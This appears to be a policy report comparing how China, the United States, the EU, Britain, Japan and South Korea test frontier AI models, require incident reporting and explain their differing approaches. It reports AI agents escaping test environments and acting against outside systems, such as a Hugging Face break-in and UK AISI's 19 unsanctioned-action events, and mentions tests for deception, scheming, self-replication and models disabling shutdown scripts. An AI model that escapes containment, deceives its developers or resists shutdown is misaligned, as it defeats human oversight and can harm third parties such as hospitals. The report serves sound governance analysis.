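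This reply is partly persuasive. A trained recruiter who reads the file before seeing the candidate's rank, has five minutes to do so, and can overrule the agent without justifying it to three managers will catch more errors than one who clicks through a list. The European and Californian definitions already require reviewers to have competence and authority, and under either one a company would struggle to defend 20 seconds per file as a real review. But none of the four legal systems sets a minimum time per case or requires the company to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

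Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve that justification. A private employer doesn't answer to voters, but it could still test its reviewers with files whose correct outcome it knows. The closest existing duty is the impact assessment that China and the EU require before use, though a company can complete one without running such a test. California has moved the other way, and in the final version of its rules on risk assessments, the California Privacy Protection Agency deleted the language on evaluating whether a system needs human involvement.

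## Who tests frontier models, and what happens when a test goes wrong?

Governments that test frontier models, like a person who reviews a hiring agent's rejections, need the skill to notice a mistake and the authority to correct it, but they rarely give both to the same agency. Britain and the United States run institutes that test for dangerous capabilities but cannot block a release. China's internet regulator can suspend a public chatbot, but the tests it requires are mostly about content.

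### The British, American and Japanese institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests what models know about chemistry and biology, how well they carry out cyberattacks, and how long a task they can finish without help. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models succeeded at hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by the time of the report. In cybersecurity, they advanced in two years from beginner tasks to some that typically require ten years' experience. They also outperformed experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. These tests measure ability, and a criminal would still have to get past a model's safeguards and find the equipment.

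The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work, and the two institutes sometimes test together. In July 2026 they examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI (2026) published the results a week after the model came out and a few days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, the files that let anyone run the model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. The testers also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

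How much the testers could learn depended on their access. They ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which is hard to do without the developer's help. They could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and their overall cyber score for it is based on 41 tasks from a single benchmark.

Some American tests concern political content rather than catastrophic risk. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) scored how often models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. China requires its public chatbots to answer political questions acceptably, so both governments test political content, but they favor opposite answers.

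Britain gave the forerunner of its institute £100 million in 2023, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. Neither figure is current, but Britain started with the larger investment. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine US agencies and offices with a part in frontier AI and concludes that none of them is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions.

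Japan's AI Basic Plan, as revised in July 2026, calls for substantially expanding the Japan AI Safety Institute's capabilities in cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to The Nation (Thailand). Asia Today reports that the immediate cause of the revision was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. The most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, so the Japanese institute can test them before release only if those companies agree.

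### What Chinese testers look for

Siddiqui and colleagues compared American and Chinese documents in 2024 and found a clear contrast on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. American laboratories wrote in their technical reports and safety policies that they needed to test for these capabilities. Chinese companies knew about such tests, and Tencent mentioned them in a white paper. But Baichuan, for example, published evaluations that covered its models' general abilities and alignment, not dangerous capabilities. The standards committee TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft of its chatbot standard but removed the reference from a later draft.

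Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Chinese laboratories acknowledge the American practice but have not yet adopted it systematically. Their sample was uneven, comparing material from three leading American companies with 13 corporate documents from a more scattered Chinese industry. It also couldn't include tests that companies hadn't disclosed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber ability without publishing the results, so part of the gap may have been in disclosure rather than testing.

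Chinese researchers have narrowed the gap since then. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with two kinds of limit. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more supervision, and one that crosses a "red line" can face restrictions on its release or further development. In biology, for instance, a model crosses the red line if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. In July 2026 the two organisations issued version 2.0, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites.

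The laboratory applied the first version to recent models in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It covered seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs out of control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication or deception, but none reached it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research. The update, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), has more complex cyber scenarios and examines whether agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. Its five areas do not include biological or chemical risks.

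British and Chinese testers both study dangerous cyber abilities and models that act on their own. But how reassuring the Shanghai results are depends on which red lines the laboratory chose, and the results go out of date quickly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that the group's risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

Concordia's work is also useful because it compares companies from different countries. An earlier summary of its results, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, gave the GPT and Claude models consistently low risk scores, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply before falling. Concordia is itself Chinese and still published these results, which are unflattering to Chinese companies, so its work is more than promotion.

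CAICT, the state research institute that once listed hazardous chemicals alongside gambling, has also changed its tests. According to AI Safety in China, the benchmark CAICT released in February 2026 includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices, and the tests it had announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. Including these risks in the benchmark is evidence that CAICT intends to test for them, but outsiders can't learn much from it until CAICT publishes the scores.

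China also has a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). It is a network of people who already work at Tsinghua University, CAICT and other institutions, and it has no budget or staff of its own, according to a ChinaTalk article on safety funding. Its activities include meetings, such as a July 2026 discussion of evaluation and standards described in Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The Asia Society concludes that Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered body to evaluate frontier risks.

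### What the companies do with the results

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release. An updated pledge in July 2025 added misuse in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. They also cite a Concordia survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Of the 20 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so, including all three from China.

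Test results can still affect a release. Z.ai, one of the three, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But the company also advertised the model's skill, claiming that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described Chinese laboratories as pushing ahead while some American ones slowed their releases. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders, and it may be one, since they must find a flaw before they can repair it. The delay also gives defenders some time to prepare.

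### Money for independent work

ChinaTalk argues that the main obstacle to AI safety work in China is a lack of money and jobs, not ideology. Many talented people there would like to do this work full-time, but they have almost no options outside some underfunded doctoral programmes and a handful of posts. The author estimates that Western philanthropy for AI safety totals between $250 million and $600 million a year, and says that independent work in China has "basically no money". There is no comparably precise figure for China.

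Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and companies supplied 77% of the Chinese total. Most of the money goes to established causes, with health and education receiving more than 60%. Two laws from 2016 help explain why a rich donor can't easily change this. The Charity Law places charity work under the Party's leadership. The law on foreign organisations requires them to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under police supervision. In the years after it took effect, many Chinese non-profits that had received 80% to 90% of their money from abroad began to get that share at home.

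The state therefore pays for most safety research and decides where it takes place. CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory also have other missions, and the laboratory builds its own family of models, so safety competes with other work for money and staff. Governments fund the British and American institutes too, so state funding is not in itself a weakness. However, China largely lacks a second set of testers who can pursue an unpopular question or contradict the official answer. Concordia does some of this, but it is one small organisation.

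### A model reaches an outside system

The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* mentions several escapes from test environments at American companies, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. In August, the American security firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had left a British-designed test environment but had not tried to breach other companies' websites.

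Public testers have had the same problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. UK AISI and two developers published accounts of such cases. These accounts let others improve their own test environments, but publication depended on the organisations' willingness to admit a failure.

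To compare the legal duties, suppose a large company is testing an unreleased model as an agent. On a Monday morning, the agent leaves the test environment and enters a server outside the company. An engineer notices at 11 a.m. and shuts the agent down. In the mild version, the server belongs to a freight company, the agent reads some files, and nobody is hurt. In the severe version, it belongs to a hospital, the admissions system fails, and patients are in danger.

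**European Union.** Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer must report a serious incident to the AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must report within two days if the model causes "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Other harms have different deadlines. In the hospital case, the company might have to report by Wednesday morning. But if the hospital restores its system from a backup, the disruption may not be irreversible, and a longer deadline may apply. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so the company has less reason to stay silent.

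The developer has a stronger argument that it does not have to report at all, because the Act's exclusion of research models may cover an unreleased model. If the agent runs on a new version of a model already on sale, the AI Office has a better case for requiring a report.

**California and New York.** California's SB 53, which also covers internal models, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report in the hospital case would therefore be due by 11 a.m. on Tuesday. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours, which in this example means Thursday morning.

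An AI agent that only gains access to a freight company's server may not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. Loss of control qualifies if it causes death or injury. Deception of the developer can qualify without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

No general US federal law on frontier AI requires the developer to report the escape. The leaders of Trump's new task force have warned companies against "delayed notification", and a company with government contracts would probably take that warning seriously. Britain has no frontier AI law, so the developer doesn't have to tell UK AISI, and the institute can't order the developer to stop. In both countries, the hospital may have its own duties under cybersecurity or privacy law, but those concern its network and its patients' data.

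**China.** China has the shortest reporting deadline, which comes from its general rules on cybersecurity incidents. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report an incident above a certain severity to the provincial internet regulator. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their supervising agency and the police. If the hospital's network counts as critical, its report is due by noon on Monday. The hospital has the clearest duty to report, because the incident happened on its network. Whether the developer must also report depends on what happened to its own network. In the mild version, the incident may not be severe enough for anyone to have to report it. The Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in the most serious cases of failing to protect a network.

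China also has emergency plans that mention AI. The national plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260's non-binding 2025 guide to emergencies in generative AI services sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It divides the response into preparation, early warning, rescue and recovery, and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues consider China's system for reporting and responding to incidents more developed than its measures to prevent a catastrophe during research.

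No general AI law in Japan requires the developer to report the failed test to anyone or sets a deadline for doing so. Asia Today, citing the newspaper Mainichi, reports that the government's powers to investigate, advise and publish are meant for malicious businesses. A careful company whose test went wrong is not malicious, though officials could argue that it had used AI by an inappropriate method. If personal data leaked, the data protection law could require a separate report.

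| | Who must be told | How soon | Who may order a stop | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | Without undue delay; two or five days for some incidents under the Code | The Commission, for models on the market | Up to 3% of turnover |
| California | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Nobody under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
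| New York (from 2027) | The new state AI office | 72 hours | Nobody under the RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal level | Nobody under a general AI law | No deadline | Nobody under a general AI law | None |
| Britain | Nobody under an AI law | No deadline | Nobody under an AI law | None |
| China | Internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the supervising agency and police | Four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure | Internet regulator, for public AI services | Up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
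| Japan | Nobody under the AI Promotion Act | No deadline | Nobody under the AI Promotion Act | None, but possible publicity |

### Near misses and stop orders

The freight company's case could go unreported almost everywhere, although it might be the best available warning of a case like the hospital's. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules that found neither requires near misses to be reported or provides a way to treat several small incidents as one reportable incident. A developer could have ten harmless escapes in a month without any authority seeing the pattern.

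The problem extends beyond those two systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Chinese researchers led the writing, and a Cambridge academic co-led the programme. The report recommends keeping human takeover, rollback and shutdown available for the gravest risks.

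Powers to stop a model have a similar gap, because the clearest ones apply to models and services already available to the public. The Chinese regulator's power to suspend a chatbot, for example, does not apply to a model that a company only tests internally. According to AI Safety in China, an earlier World Internet Conference report proposed international emergency protocols that could suspend risky experiments as well as halt deployment. These protocols would cover laboratory work, but they remain a proposal.

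Chinese authorities have other ways to act fast. In early 2026, many companies and local governments in China began to use OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned that it could misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. They could do this partly because the state controls those organisations, and the restrictions would not have stopped a private developer's experiment. Even so, they are better evidence of how China would respond to a dangerous agent than the wording of an emergency plan.

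### Powers, capacity or evidence?

The governments differ most in their legal powers, but in this example those powers would take effect late. The engineer shut the agent down at 11 a.m., before any official had to know about it. A fine would not help the hospital on Monday morning, though it might persuade the company to build a safer test environment next time.

Technical capacity matters most for this risk, because nobody can report or stop an escape before someone notices it. That capacity includes being able to build a secure test environment, and UK AISI's 19 events show that even a specialist institute can struggle to do so. China and the West differ less in this capacity than the 2024 comparison suggested. The Shanghai laboratory tests for many of the same dangers as its British and American counterparts.

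A larger difference is how closely the experts work with people who have legal powers. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions, not including the United States or China, and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. In China, the experts work more closely with people who have such powers. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory, also chairs the TC260 working group on AI safety standards, which started work in March 2026. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk and to make developers commit in advance to safeguards at set levels of danger. Britain would need a new statute to impose these requirements.

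China is weaker on published evidence. Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory publish results, but most companies don't, and CAICT has usually made its scores anonymous. A hospital in Osaka choosing between an American and a Chinese model can read what CAISI and UK AISI found about Kimi K3, but it can't use an anonymous CAICT score to judge the model it is about to buy.

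## How do specialists explain the difference?

Specialists disagree about how far apart China and Western countries are on AI risk, and about what caused the gap. Most of them compare China only with the United States. Japan and South Korea are a useful check on their explanations, because a claim about "East Asian" attitudes ought to fit those countries too.

### Shared fears, different priorities

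Brian Tse of Concordia AI says that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks". The Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia quotes him as saying that the difference is in "how risks are framed and prioritised". TC260's examples of models that disable shutdown scripts support his view, since they could have come from a Western laboratory. Chinese readers also know the Western arguments. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published by AI Frontiers, followed Chinese coverage of four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years, and found urgent and credible summaries. The coverage conveyed the technical warning but often left out competition with the United States and the Communist Party's control.

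Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology policy, stresses the differences. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), he argues that Chinese policymakers worry mainly about political and social harm, such as deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, psychological dependence, and unrest that could threaten the Party. He also gives a technical reason. Chinese companies are working on AI that improves itself, but they have fewer chips and slower progress, so they think self-improvement is still far from taking off. Policymakers seem to agree.

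Tse is talking about experts and Chan about officials, so both can be right. Framework 3.0 supports Tse's claim of agreement, and the binding rules support Chan's claim, since they cover content, labels and AI companions. But "prioritised" is a bigger concession than it sounds, because policies differ in substance when one government puts a risk in a rule with penalties and another puts it in guidance, even if their experts have similar fears.

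Chan's claim that the Chinese think runaway self-improvement is distant is harder to assess. TC260 wrote in September 2026 that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency. Chinese companies may not see it as distant either. Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI*. One of them, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, calls himself an outlier for believing that Chinese companies take self-improvement and artificial general intelligence (AGI) more seriously than most observers think. DeepSeek and Moonshot name AGI as their goal.

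Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave Thompson a different explanation for the officials' calm. He said Americans have long fitted every incident into a story about AGI approaching, while China's leaders judge new evidence without that conclusion in mind. If so, a few bad incidents could quickly change the leaders' views. Chan already sees limited signs of such a change. Officials issued warnings about the OpenClaw agent and Anthropic's Mythos, state media covered the attack on Hugging Face widely, and Xi mentioned "loss of control" in July.

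### Control against speed

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) argues that Americans are debating safety against speed, while the main tension in China is between control and speed. Control here means the Communist Party's command of information, data and social order. The paper comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition.

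Lee's best evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk and began with political security, warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could trigger unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology, but not slowing AI down.

Lee also says that the security ministry and the internet regulator favour control, while the economic planning agency and the industry ministry favour speed. Under the AI Plus programme, the use of smart devices and AI agents is supposed to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Researchers who study frontier risks, such as those at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, appear to have much less authority than either side.

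This division explains the May 2026 policy on agents fairly well, since agencies from both camps issued it and it both promotes and restrains agents. Lee accepts that the two camps are harder to tell apart in practice. Lee's description of the United States is less convincing, because the Trump administration has mostly favoured speed, while researchers, state legislators and some companies have made the case for safety. Lee is therefore comparing a public argument in the United States with a tension inside the other country's government.

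Samm Sacks of the think tank New America objects to a cruder contrast, that American researchers protect humanity while China protects only the Party. In a November 2026 article for the *Financial Times*, which the newspaper *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, she writes that people use this contrast as an excuse to block new safeguards in the United States. She agrees that Party control is central to Chinese regulation, but describes a September report on frontier risks, linked to China's internet regulator, that a reader could at first mistake for an American or European memo.

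Sacks adds that some Chinese rules go further than Western ones, and her main example is the rules on AI companions. She also cites a September ruling by the Supreme People's Court that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and damage. Public grievances matter too. Protests by taxi drivers caught the leadership's attention when Baidu's driverless taxis arrived in Wuhan, and courts around the country have sided with people who lost their jobs to AI.

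Lee's account does not cover these cases, because a court that compensates a dismissed worker is neither policing information nor speeding up adoption. Sacks thinks the Party still has a motive of its own, since it needs to respond to public demands to stay in power. However, her examples of binding protection concern workers and consumers, and she can point only to reports and guidance on catastrophic risk.

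### Do East Asian traditions make machines less threatening?

The cultural explanation is popular in the press. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) contrasts a Chinese view of AI as part of nature with apocalyptic Western visions of it. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, told Thompson that science fiction had deeply shaped the people who build AI in the West. But his examples, such as the novels of Iain M. Banks, describe a happy future with intelligent machines, so they would explain Western enthusiasm better than Western fear.

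Gal (2019) offers a more careful version in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, which examines whether people in China, Japan and South Korea see AI and robots as tools or partners. According to the abstract, reproduced on the website Finadium, South Korea is at the tool end, Japan is at the partner end and China is in the middle.

Heath (2020) summarizes the reasons Gal's chapter gives for the difference. In Japan, Shinto belief holds that spirits can live in objects, and some broken Aibo robot dogs have received religious rites. Children there have grown up with friendly robots in cartoons since *Astro Boy* in 1952. China has a robot monk with over a million followers, and many users of the chatbot XiaoIce regard it as a friend or love interest. South Korea's official guidelines place humans clearly above machines, although its television dramas cast robots as relatives and lovers.

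Gal does not claim that these traditions determine policy. According to her evidence, official policy was moving towards treating AI as a tool even in Japan, where many people want robots as partners. Japan's Social Principles of 2019 also treated AI as a tool.

Opinion surveys do show that people in East Asia worry less:

- In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of respondents in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.
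- In a 2023 Ipsos poll, 23% of Japanese respondents said AI products made them nervous, compared with 69% of Australians.
- In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans.

These figures need some caution because Ipsos polls people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Low anxiety is also different from enthusiasm. In a Japanese government survey for the 2024 fiscal year, only about 27% of people in Japan had ever used generative AI, compared with 81% in China and 69% in the United States. Japanese people also don't clearly feel warmer towards robots than people elsewhere. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries and found that Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests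 and that Americans were the most positive.

Even if the survey gap is real, it does not predict a country's laws. Americans are among the most worried about AI but have no general federal law on it, while South Koreans are among the least worried and have one. Japan and China both have long Buddhist and Confucian traditions, yet Japan relies on guidance and China on binding rules. Comfort with machines can also lead to stricter rules, as when Chinese regulators restricted AI companions because people were becoming attached to them.

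Culture also does not explain differences within one country. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that American models score better on safety than Chinese ones largely because of two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Without them, most of the gap disappears, although Chinese models remain easier to manipulate than Google's or xAI's. If a Western fear of machines made developers careful, it should have affected the other American companies too.

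### Is human control a regional value?

If human control were a particularly East Asian concern, statements of AI principles from elsewhere should rarely mention it. Several research teams have counted how often different principles appear in such statements. In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 documents and found transparency in 73 and fairness in 68. They had no separate category for human control. The closest one, freedom and autonomy, appeared in 34.

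Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) used human control as a category in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* and found it in 69% of 36 prominent documents from governments, companies and other organisations around the world. Human control was therefore a common theme worldwide, though less common than privacy, accountability or fairness, which appeared in all 36 documents.

The 69% and Jobin's 34 out of 84 (40%) measure different things. Fjeld and colleagues counted human review of automated decisions, the ability to opt out of them, and more general calls for control. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Freedom and autonomy* quotes a passage in which Jobin and colleagues' category includes consent and freedom from manipulation or surveillance. A document could support all of these without mentioning a way to stop an AI system.

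The samples are also uneven. More than a third of Jobin's documents came from the United States and Britain, and four came from Japan. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) later expanded the sample to 200 documents and examined who produced them as well as what they contained. Such counts can disprove the idea that only East Asian governments talk about human control, but they can't establish that the term means the same thing in two different documents.

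ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, argue that people exaggerate disagreement between East and West. They write that real differences in values exist, but that claims about how those differences appear in practice often rest on unexamined assumptions and lack evidence. Both "Eastern" and "Western" thought contain many traditions. People can also agree on a practical measure while disagreeing about the principle behind it. For example, a Confucian and a liberal might support the same hospital rule requiring a doctor to check a diagnosis, but for different reasons.

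The team drew on a 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions. Some participants knew of meetings about Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese people. People at such meetings can easily make mistakes about China. But the workshop's participants already wanted to cooperate, so they may have been inclined to see disagreement as misunderstanding. China has since required generative AI to uphold socialist values, and better translation will not make that requirement acceptable to the EU.

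Misunderstanding can also make countries look more alike than they are. In 2025, the China Media Project objected to a growing belief among Western researchers that China was coming to share their idea of AI safety. Because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", two officials can agree that it is important while thinking of different dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues propose translating key documents and exchanging researchers, which would help with both kinds of mistake.

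### Who holds power over companies?

The political explanation starts from the Party's authority over companies and citizens. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes China's quiet public debate on AI to "control, not consent". Opinion polls may therefore be misleading, because people who can't safely oppose a technology may seem to welcome it.

Political power also affects which risks companies take seriously. Lee points out that a Chinese developer can put its whole business at risk by breaking the rules on political content. Testing for future dangerous abilities is less urgent. The regulator can also delay products. Channel NewsAsia reported that Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while officials finished the rules on generative AI.

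Some people in China think the state could handle a rogue AI, and the government's pandemic lockdowns made that confidence plausible. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which summarises a *New York Times* report, describes the response they imagine: pull the plug, shut down the internet and detain those responsible. Such confidence is a reason to worry less about loss of control, but it may be misplaced. Police can't recall a model that people abroad have already downloaded, and an agent may have done its damage before officials shut down a network.

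The political explanation accounts for the socialist values in China's rules and for companies' quick obedience. It explains less well what the rules leave out. A government strong enough to suspend a chatbot could also make developers test whether their models help to build biological weapons, but NDTV notes that the law requires no such test. NDTV also reports that a draft cybercrime law would require companies to prevent their models from producing malicious code. If it passes, the state will be using its power against one of the dangers that most concern Western researchers.

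Comparing Japan and the United States with the EU complicates the explanation further. Companies in all three can challenge the government in independent courts and have powerful lobbyists, yet Japan and the United States rely mainly on voluntary measures for frontier AI, while the EU passed a binding law. Who holds power determines what a government can impose and whose interests it protects first, but whether the government uses that power on a particular risk depends on what it would gain or lose.

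### Chips, open models and catching up

The strategic explanation is stronger here. Chinese developers have less computing power than their American rivals and want to catch up, so a slowdown would hurt them more than it would hurt the Americans. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to solve the hard problems of alignment and security first, and hope to build on that work.

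Researchers may also expect AGI to come from the technology their country is best equipped to develop. Thompson quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI emerging gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. China has a strong robotics industry but fewer advanced chips than the United States, where robotics is weaker.

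China also has a commercial and diplomatic interest in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to the notes for the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Strict controls on releasing weights would threaten that position. In the episode, Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem.

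Developers also give a principled reason for openness. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears a society in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. He also says he feels forced to take part in the race because other companies would carry on without him. Western researchers describe the same pressure, so there is little sign of a cultural divide on this point.

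China sometimes seems to put other goals ahead of rapid AI development. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* points out that China refused to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration had made them available. This may show restraint, but it could equally show a wish to stop depending on American suppliers, which would fit the supply-chain complaints in TC260's Framework.

The strategic explanation is also the easiest to reconcile with policy change. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) compares AI safety with climate policy. Chinese officials long resisted binding limits on emissions because they feared slower economic growth, and some commentators called climate change a Western plot to hold China back. Then a 2006 study by twelve government agencies found that warming already threatened China's food supply. By 2011, clean technology was a core part of the five-year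 plan. State media now describe calls for an AI slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", but Chan thinks officials will act on the largest AI risks once they see them as a domestic problem.

The comparison has limits. Clean technology gave China a large export industry, and nobody has shown that safer AI would do the same. Droughts and floods were also visible in China before policy changed, whereas the best-known escapes of AI agents have involved American companies. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's position on open models, but judging by its handling of Covid-19, she expects Beijing would shut outsiders out rather than tell them what had happened.

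The desire to develop AI quickly can't fully explain the difference, because countries that lead in AI share it. The United States has the most advanced models, and its president has promised not to "stifle" them. Strategic interests help explain why neither Washington nor Beijing limits the development of frontier models, but they do little to explain why China has detailed rules on chatbots and the US federal government does not.

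### South Korea as a third case

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its most important category is "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in healthcare, nuclear facilities, hiring and lending. Companies that provide these systems must manage their risks, explain their results as far as technically possible, and arrange for people to manage and supervise them. The EU will also make human oversight a legal duty from December 2027.

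The Act also covers the largest models. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life if it meets certain conditions, including training with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses. Penalties are much lower than in Europe, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). Companies can incur this fine by defying an official order to correct a breach, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. South Korea's data protection law separately lets people refuse fully automated decisions that seriously affect their rights, much like Article 24 in China.

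| | Japan | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of AI, according to Gal | Closer to partner | In the middle | Closer to tool |
| Political system | Democracy | One-party state | Democracy |
| Position in frontier AI | Relies mostly on foreign models | Close behind the United States | Behind both, with its own developers |
| Human supervision of high-risk uses | Advice | No general duty | Binding duty |
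| Extreme risks from the largest models | Voluntary code | Guidance | Binding duties above a threshold |

Gal's ranking fits this table better than the general claim about East Asia does. South Korea, which most clearly treats AI as a tool, has made human supervision a legal requirement, while Japan, which is the most open to machine partners, only advises it. With only three countries, the match could easily be a coincidence. A simpler explanation for South Korea's law is that it was modeled on the EU's. South Korea's parliament passed the Act in December 2024, less than five months after the EU's AI Act entered into force, and both laws apply their main duties to a list of sensitive uses.

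The other two explanations also do not fully account for South Korea. It is a democracy like Japan but chose a binding law, so the political system did not determine the choice. Like China, it is trying to catch up with the leaders, yet it still put duties on its own developers, although the low fines and the grace period suggest that legislators were worried about slowing them down. Japan probably chose guidance more because its ministries trust companies to follow official advice than because of any belief about robots. South Korean companies also receive official advice, but their legislators decided that it was not enough.

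## Do governments act on their words when they negotiate?

South Korea legally requires human supervision of high-impact AI, yet in September 2026 it did not join the 22 countries that declared that AI must stay under human direction, supervision and control. Whether a government signs a declaration is therefore an imperfect guide to its policy. A signature is better evidence when it requires a government to make a significant concession, such as letting outsiders test its companies' models or giving up a weapon it could have built. Most AI diplomacy since 2023 has required only minor concessions from the signatories.

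### From Bletchley to Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, Japan, Britain, 24 other countries and the EU signed a declaration on frontier AI. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of unintended problems in keeping such models aligned with human intent. Human oversight appeared only in a long list of matters to address, alongside privacy and fairness. The signatories accepted no limit on any model, but they agreed to support a scientific network, as The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network* reported. Related work led to the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025.

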